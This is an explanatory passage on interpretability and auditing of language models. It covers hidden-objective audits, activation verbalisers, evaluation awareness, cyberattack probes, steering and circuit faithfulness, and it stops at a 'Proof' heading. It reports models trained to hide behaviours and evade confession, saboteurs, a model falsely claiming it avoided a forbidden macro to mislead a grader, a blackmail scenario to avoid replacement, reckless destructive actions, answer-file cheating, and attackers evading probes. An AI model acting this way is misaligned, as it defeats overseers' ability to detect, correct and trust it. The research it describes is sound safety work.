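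For a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each model its behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess by having them imitate evasive answers. For some models they also penalised confessions, which worked better. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

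With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used another language model to write many varied texts, which the audited model continued without the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which had the audited model write user messages or continue replies whose first words were fixed, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The table compares the best of these three tools with five that use the model's internals, including SAEs and steering.

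| How researchers planted and hid the behaviour | Five internal tools, average | Best external tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, evasive answers | 46.9%, against 40.2% for conversation alone | 86.6% |
| Documents, penalised confessions | 3.5 points below conversation alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations, evasive answers | About 34%, the same as conversation alone | Modest gain |
| Conversations, penalised confessions | 3.8 points below conversation alone | At most 2.1 points above conversation alone |

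The two highest figures probably overstate how well the external tool would work on flaws that arise by themselves. A model that has learned its behaviour from documents tends to produce similar text when it continues a document, but such flaws would not usually come with a written description.

On one model sceptical of AI regulation, SAE features about governance raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16, although the external tools reached 15. On another, which wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. None of the internal tools revealed that a third model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. One likely reason is that several of the tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which would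 not mention these researchers.

A tool can also make an audit worse. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the models often generated false confessions, which the agent followed as leads.

External tools don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which auditors with only external access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

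Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the behavioural audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They used five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it aggregated the results. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that does.

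### Turning activations into text

Auditors could work faster if they could read an activation as a sentence instead of a list of features. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activation and answers questions about it. Its training examples come from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the answer. For instance, if a user asks for a paradox about quantum mechanics, researchers can take an activation from later in the conversation and train the oracle to answer that the assistant will discuss one.

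However, the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle generated a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

Their natural language autoencoder does not use the question. It works like an SAE but produces a short text instead of a list of active features.

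1. Researchers take an activation h from a middle-to-late layer of the model.
2. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A reconstructor, made from the model's earlier layers, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|².

Reconstruction quality is 1 − (average squared error)/(average squared distance of h from its mean). If the average squared distance is 1 and the average squared error is 0.3, the text preserves 70% of the variation in h. The trained versions for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

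This training does not require the text to be readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised large changes in the verbaliser's writing. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

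Researchers can edit a description of a model's activations to test whether what it describes affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the better choice, so it can't simply have promoted those words. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

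The best evidence comes from a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

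The verbaliser's descriptions also contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. These results cover only claims that can be checked against the input text, which excludes any claim that the model intends to deceive someone.

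The initial summaries make this more worrying because the team produced them by asking Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The verbaliser may therefore have learned to write descriptions that sound like a model's thoughts even when the activation doesn't support them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

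In the Marks game, agents with this tool found the hidden objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on general text did not help. The verbaliser had not been trained on the invented documents either, but it started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them. A verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training did well without reading any activations.

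The method takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts to read.

### A global workspace

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously. A small selection of their results enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use them and the person can put them into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked whether language models have representations that play a similar role.

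They began with the J-lens, the tool that estimates which words an activation makes a model likely to say. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts, to separate a general readiness to say a word from the use of that word in one context. Each word in the vocabulary then has its own vector, vᵢ. The J-space consists of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors:

h = Σ cᵢvᵢ, with no negative cᵢ and at most k of them above zero.

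This resembles an SAE whose dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary instead of from training. With the J-space suppressed, models still wrote fluently and understood their input, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

A training experiment tested whether the same representations also guide behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Ablating those representations largely reversed the improvement.

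In audits, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These words are good leads, but auditors still have to interpret them. For example, "fictional" appeared both when a model represented its situation as a test and when it was playing a character other than Claude, so the word alone doesn't establish that a model suspects a test.

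The decomposition can also introduce errors. There are more word vectors than dimensions, so the same activation can be decomposed in many ways, and the researchers describe the choice of k as somewhat arbitrary. The output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). While they were writing, Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that models share the brain's full architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

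### When a model represents its situation as a test

Anthropic now uses these methods when it examines its commercial models. One common target is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently in use. Models sometimes state this suspicion in their written reasoning, but it may be present even when the transcript doesn't mention it.

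Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation without writing so. They had the verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote about being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critical post about the method, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary user conversations.

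The percentages mean little on their own because each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged, so one false alarm in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. Comparisons are more informative, so the team changed things that should make a test more or less obvious. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case.

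They also steered the model with a vector made by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested. Measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. But in the blackmail scenario, where a model could use its knowledge of an affair to avoid being replaced, the verbaliser detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it. Most of the sampled tokens were outside the relevant passage, and even those next to it often showed no sign of awareness.

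A model can also be aware that it is being tested without behaving differently. On programming benchmarks, some descriptions only noted that a task had the SWE-bench format, and a model could recognise the format and still write the same code. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to suppress it and observe what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated J-space representations such as "fake" and "fictional", the model could show malicious tendencies that it had not shown otherwise. In such cases, its good behaviour in the test depended at least partly on those representations.

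Unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks) describe a wider search. According to *Section 4b*, an automated system sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for SAE features related to deception, distress and cheating for reward. *White-Box Interpretability* explains that researchers used gradients to select the most influential features. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal evidence suggested that the model considered it might be in a test.

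One training transcript shows why developers examine a model's internals. Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using a macro, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. It gave no reason in its written output, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. Anyone who read the code could see the false declaration, but the supposed motive comes from the descriptions and may be a plausible invention.

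The later system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic says its internal analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. It is still unclear whether the representation of wrongdoing holds the model back, as the security features in Mythos Preview apparently did, or has no effect on the choice.

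Some of these assessments also rely heavily on models related to the one being assessed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model, and that agreement between evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions. The concern about shared assumptions also applies to natural language autoencoders, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model being studied and other Claude models judge much of what it writes.

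### Planted and natural flaws

Model organisms may be easier to audit than models whose flaws arose naturally in training. Their makers usually plant one behaviour with a short, specialised round of training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes only a small, readable part of the model's representations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will help with naturally occurring ones.

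The Marks model is an extreme case because its training data included a paper about its own flaw. A method that looks for words can find "reward model bias" in this model because the phrase appeared in that data. An objective that developed gradually, over many kinds of rewarded task, might be spread across the model and have no convenient name.

The language-switching fault and the macro show that internal methods can help with problems nobody planted. In both cases, though, the model had already done something visibly odd, and the descriptions suggested why. Finding an objective that has had no visible effect is harder, and researchers can't measure how often they succeed. In AuditBench, researchers planted the behaviour, so they know that the best tool missed it in 42% of runs. If an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, the model may have no hidden objective, or the audit may have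 missed one. Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on model organisms made in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them most resembles a future model with a flaw nobody planted.

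## Detecting and steering behaviour without a full explanation

Unlike auditors searching for an undisclosed objective, developers sometimes know exactly what they are looking for, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. If they only want to detect these requests with little compute, or to change how the model responds to them, they don't need a circuit or an attribution graph.

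### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. The simplest kind is linear:

score = b + (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at token j in one chosen layer, n is the number of tokens, and w and b are the only learned values. Researchers collect texts with and without the property, label them, and save the model's activations on each. Training then adjusts w and b so that the probability is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for those without it. The finished system raises an alarm when the probability exceeds a threshold.

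In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the detection threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on a separate set of examples, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

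Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a linear probe on vectors of 5,000 numbers adds only about 5,000 multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model itself. Having a comparable language model read every conversation could double the cost of the service. Kramár and colleagues' best probes, which were somewhat more elaborate than the formula above, classified requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

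### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million prompts.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are right. If the service refused every flagged prompt, it would turn away about a hundred harmless users for each attacker it stopped. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. To make half the alarms right without missing more attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

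This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is very high, and uses the language model only for scores in between. With the language model handling 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

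If the second classifier had the same error rates as the probe in the table and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both may flag an unusual but legitimate security test as an attack.

### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores across all tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose the 20 tokens describing an attack each score +5 and every other token scores −1. In a 40-token prompt, the average is +2 and the probe flags the attack. If an attacker pastes the same 20 tokens into a 10,000-token document, the average falls to about −0.99 and the probe misses the attack.

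One solution, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead of the average, so the surrounding text can't dilute the signal. It does this for several learned directions and adds up the results. But a single odd token in a long document could cause a false alarm. Another version takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one.

Training on long prompts would be more direct, but the team found that it took more than ten times the computing resources for similar results. Reliable detection needed varied training data as well as a better way of combining tokens. Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) remained difficult. The new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence. Google still uses such probes in its public Gemini services, where a filter that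 needs little computation can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can get past it.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A linear probe can use every direction in the residual stream, including some that separate the training examples only by chance. A probe restricted to a few features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid those directions and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this idea. They wanted to know whether SAEs could compete with ordinary methods on a task that mattered in its own right.

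The probes had to detect harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Their training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some combined a harmful request with a jailbreak, while others contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as counting the words in it. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

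The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The plain linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

Probes that used a single SAE feature were much worse and could not even fit the training examples. With around 20 features, the SAE probes did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

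The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations to test whether the SAE had lost relevant information. The probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction can therefore seem adequate in ordinary tests but lack information that matters when the inputs change. This loss can't be the whole explanation, though. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may represent accidental differences as clearly as relevant ones.

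The plain probe's score is impressive, but it doesn't rule out false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 would still flag about 2% of harmless prompts at a threshold that caught 99% of harmful ones.

SAEs did help find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for detecting harmful prompts turned out to respond to question marks. It worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this clue and several others before training the final probes, which also helped the plain probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall several promising SAE results that disappeared once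 they tried hard enough to find a strong alternative.

After these and other negative results, Smith and colleagues paused basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. The case against using SAEs as probes is strong, because a probe needs labelled examples and anyone with those can train a linear probe directly. This argument applies less to searches where nobody knows what to label.

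*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a later result that is more worrying for such searches. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but the result confirms that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

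### Steering with a difference of averages

The simplest steering vector comes from two groups of texts, one with a trait and one without:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

h′ = h + αv.

The model continues from h′ instead of h, and α sets the size of the change. If activations average (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 2) for plain ones, then v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5), which is closer to the flattering average. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. Subtracting the averages removes what the two groups share, such as their topics, but keeps every systematic difference between them, not just flattery. If the flattering answers are also longer, the vector may make answers longer too.

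Persona vectors represent character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can produce one from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector to counter an unwanted trait introduced by finetuning. They can also use it as a probe, monitoring the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along the vector. Researchers have also combined ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension.

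Adding a constant push to a model's activations changes every answer, including those that needed no correction. Capping is gentler because it only limits how far activations can move in an unwanted direction. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, describe a public demonstration in which a capped model resists drifting into harmful or flattering behaviour. They invite readers to try to break it and expect some to succeed.

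Developers can also change behaviour by prompting the model or finetuning it on examples. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods of making a model include a given concept in its answer, and found that steering with SAE features worked worse than several simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this, finding that SAE features could come close on the same benchmark to LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs relatively little compute. But the researchers used supervision to select and label the features, so their result gives little support to the original hope of finding useful features without labels.

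Choosing a feature by its description can fail because features with similar descriptions can have different effects. In May 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, for example, three features looked as though they might represent blue. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to the given prompt.

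### Side effects on other objectives

In 2024, Anthropic researchers got Claude to draft a scam email, which it normally refuses to do, by activating one feature strongly enough. They intended to override the refusal, but a steering vector v meant for something else can have the same effect if it overlaps with a direction u that influences refusal. Adding v with strength α also moves the activation along u by α(v · u), where u has length 1. If the overlap v · u is 0.1 and α is 10, the activation moves by 1 along u.

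Tests on clear cases can easily miss this. In the earlier invented example, the logit for "Sure" was 0.2 below that for "Sorry" on a borderline request and 3.2 below it on a plainly harmful one. Suppose a vector for friendliness also adds 1 to the logit for "Sure". The probability of compliance rises from 4% to 10% on the harmful request, and from 45% to 69% on the borderline one. Refusal is still the most likely reply to the harmful request, so a developer who tested only such requests and looked only at the most likely reply would see no change.

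When a model's objectives compete, researchers need to test a steering vector on borderline requests for many kinds of help. They also need to test it at several strengths, because steering more strongly can have a different effect, as it did with the "angry" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Neurons without further training

Probes need labelled examples, and SAEs need a dictionary. In the second part of their study, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap asked whether a model's own neurons could be used to detect and steer behaviour without extra training. A neuron's activation can serve as a detector, and its output vector as a steering vector. They selected neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the neurons' automated descriptions, the passages that most activated them and the words that the J-lens associated with their outputs.

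In open models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. The neurons therefore seem most useful when a developer has a new concern and no examples of it yet.

Auditors also used neurons to find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Shone and Dunlap found the neurons behind a new behaviour by comparing each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, and others had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

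This advantage depends on having the original model and on the change from finetuning being narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that simple differences in activations can also reveal what a model was finetuned on (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

### Knowledge that a test did not detect

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) reports that they used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to cyberattacks to study 23 public models that other developers had put through unlearning. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance.

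They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

Changes in neuron activity suggested how this happened. In the models that did best on the standard test of forgetting, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but still responded weakly to other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With other unlearning methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end.

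This partial explanation is useful, and reaching it did not require knowing how the model stores facts about cyberattacks. The study did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget such knowledge completely, and suggest separating it from other knowledge during training.

### Detectors as training rewards

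A probe shows that activations resemble those in its labelled examples, but not why the model produced them. A probe for cheating could fire on a plan to cheat, a discussion of cheating or a warning against it. It may also miss cheating, because the model may reach the same result through activations that the probe has not learned to recognise. Similarly, even if a steering vector stops a behaviour on every tested prompt, another mechanism may still produce it on others, much as backup heads took over in GPT-2 small.

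These gaps become more serious when developers use a probe to train a model as well as to monitor it. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a method, unveiled by Goodfire in November 2026, that uses probe signals as part of the training reward. In one experiment, models solving mathematics puzzles had access to an answer file they were not supposed to open. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces this kind of cheating, but has tested it only on models about a three-hundredth the size of the largest ones.

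A model could avoid the penalty by leaving the file closed, or by opening it without producing the activations that the probe detects. Researchers can tell which happened by checking whether the model opened the file. Booth reports that the method could also make models less eager to tell users what they want to hear, but researchers can't use the same check for flattery because it doesn't involve opening a file.

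## Testing whether an explanation is true and complete

A log can show whether a model opened a forbidden file, but not whether a researcher has correctly explained the mechanism behind that choice. To test an explanation of a language model, researchers change the model in a way that should have a particular effect if the explanation is right, then check whether the effect occurs. They can't compare the explanation with a known algorithm or check it on every input, as they could for modular addition. Matching the model's ordinary answers isn't enough, because different mechanisms can give the same answers, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms did.

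### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues applied exactly defined criteria to their indirect-object circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference after ablating everything in the model M outside the circuit C. C∖K means C without the set of parts K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

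Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task, C₁ and C₂, and needs only one of them to succeed. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing all of C₁ leaves nothing of that circuit to perform the task, while the full model still succeeds through C₂. The two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, because the model needs every part of either circuit once the other is removed.

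Testing completeness in full is rarely possible because there are too many combinations of components to check. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million subsets. The most damaging sets the team found contained heads of different classes and usually had no obvious meaning, so a person would be unlikely to think of trying them.

Arora and colleagues use a cheaper version that needs only one test. They ablate the circuit itself and check whether the model then does as badly as it does with everything ablated. With m for the measured score and ∅ for the model with every part ablated, the two ratios are

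faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. C₁ in the example scores 1 on both, so this test also shows that C₁ is missing something. But the test covers only one of the many possible sets K.

All these scores are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A circuit with a logit difference of 6 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half would appear to match a model with a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt.

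### What replaces the missing parts

The scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In an invented example, a circuit contributes 3.0 to the logit difference and one head outside it contributes 1.0. That head contributes 0.8 on average over a reference set of prompts and −1.0 on an altered prompt.

| Ablation of the outside head | Its contribution | Logit difference | Share of the original |
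|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Average | 0.8 | 3.8 | 95% |
| Resampled from the altered prompt | −1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

The circuit is the same in every row. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output, since later parts of the model may rely on its usual value. Averaging and resampling keep activations closer to their normal range, but they remove only information that varies between prompts, so constant information remains outside the circuit and can help it.

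*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such choices greatly affect the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit. It scored 87% in the original set-up and less with resampling. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, it scored well over 100%, meaning that it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

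*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports zero-ablation tests on models with at least 410 million parameters. Circuits had 35% to 90% accuracy when the selected parts kept all their outgoing connections, but at most 0.5% when the researchers also zeroed the connections outside the circuit. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

A stricter test, causal scrubbing, also resamples activations inside the circuit wherever the explanation implies that doing so should make no difference. The paper on weight-sparse models found that meeting even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing a test based on average ablation. Miller and colleagues write that the full test is often impractical because the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers.

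### A common benchmark

If every team chooses its own test, nobody can tell which method for finding circuits works best. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, ICML 2025) is meant to make such comparisons possible. It has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model that the team trained to contain a known circuit.

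Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness ratio of the circuit with a share k of the connections, the benchmark computes

performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

A high performance ratio means that the circuits do the task well. The distance is a better measure of an explanation, because a distance near zero means that the circuits behave like the model and so must include parts that work against the right answer. The table gives the distance for some of the methods. Its last column gives the chance that a method ranks a connection in the known circuit above one outside it.

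| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Llama, indirect objects | Llama, harder science questions | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching, connections | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same, with gradients from several points | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
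| Attribution patching, whole parts | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The fourth method did best on average across all tasks and both measures. It calculates gradients at several points between the altered prompt and the clean one, which reduces the error from assuming that the model responds linearly.

Activation patching's result is more surprising. The method measures each connection's effect exactly and gave the best match in GPT-2 small, yet it did worse than random circuits at finding the known connections. The team had run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, and their separate effects may not predict what happens when many are missing. This result doesn't show that the circuit the method found in GPT-2 is wrong, but nobody can fill in the last column for GPT-2 because the model's true circuit is unknown.

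In a later competition on the same benchmark, eight new methods matched or beat the earlier ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods worked particularly well, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 350 times as many parameters as the largest model in the benchmark.

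The benchmark's other half tests claims about what an activation represents. Suppose researchers think a model adds by carrying the one. They run the model on 17 + 25 and replace the activations that supposedly represent the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they are right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted result.

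Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn which directions to swap, did best. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector. On the easier science questions, for instance, the average scores across layers for the answer in Llama were 88% with distributed alignment search, 85% with plain coordinates and 74% with SAE features. No method produced clear evidence of a carry. The best average in Llama was 54%, rising to 65% in the most favourable layer.

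### Many explanations for one network

A guided search like this one can find a place in the model where a hypothesis fits, but that doesn't show that a rival hypothesis would fit less well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival hypotheses for a network small enough to make this possible. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A".

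They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations, and found 45,543 in all, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and tested them with swaps like the one for the carry. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

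As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging, because a language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into its parts. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

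These counts probably overstate the problem for larger models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so many explanations can fit. Some of the 85 circuits may also be redundant copies, in which case each would fail the completeness criterion by itself. Further experiments can also distinguish between rival explanations, as they did for the permutation networks. But when an explanation passes the usual tests, other explanations might pass them too, and preferring the simplest didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

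Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation predicts and controls the behaviour well enough. That is reasonable for many purposes, but less so for safety, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the rare input that worries a developer.

### Proof

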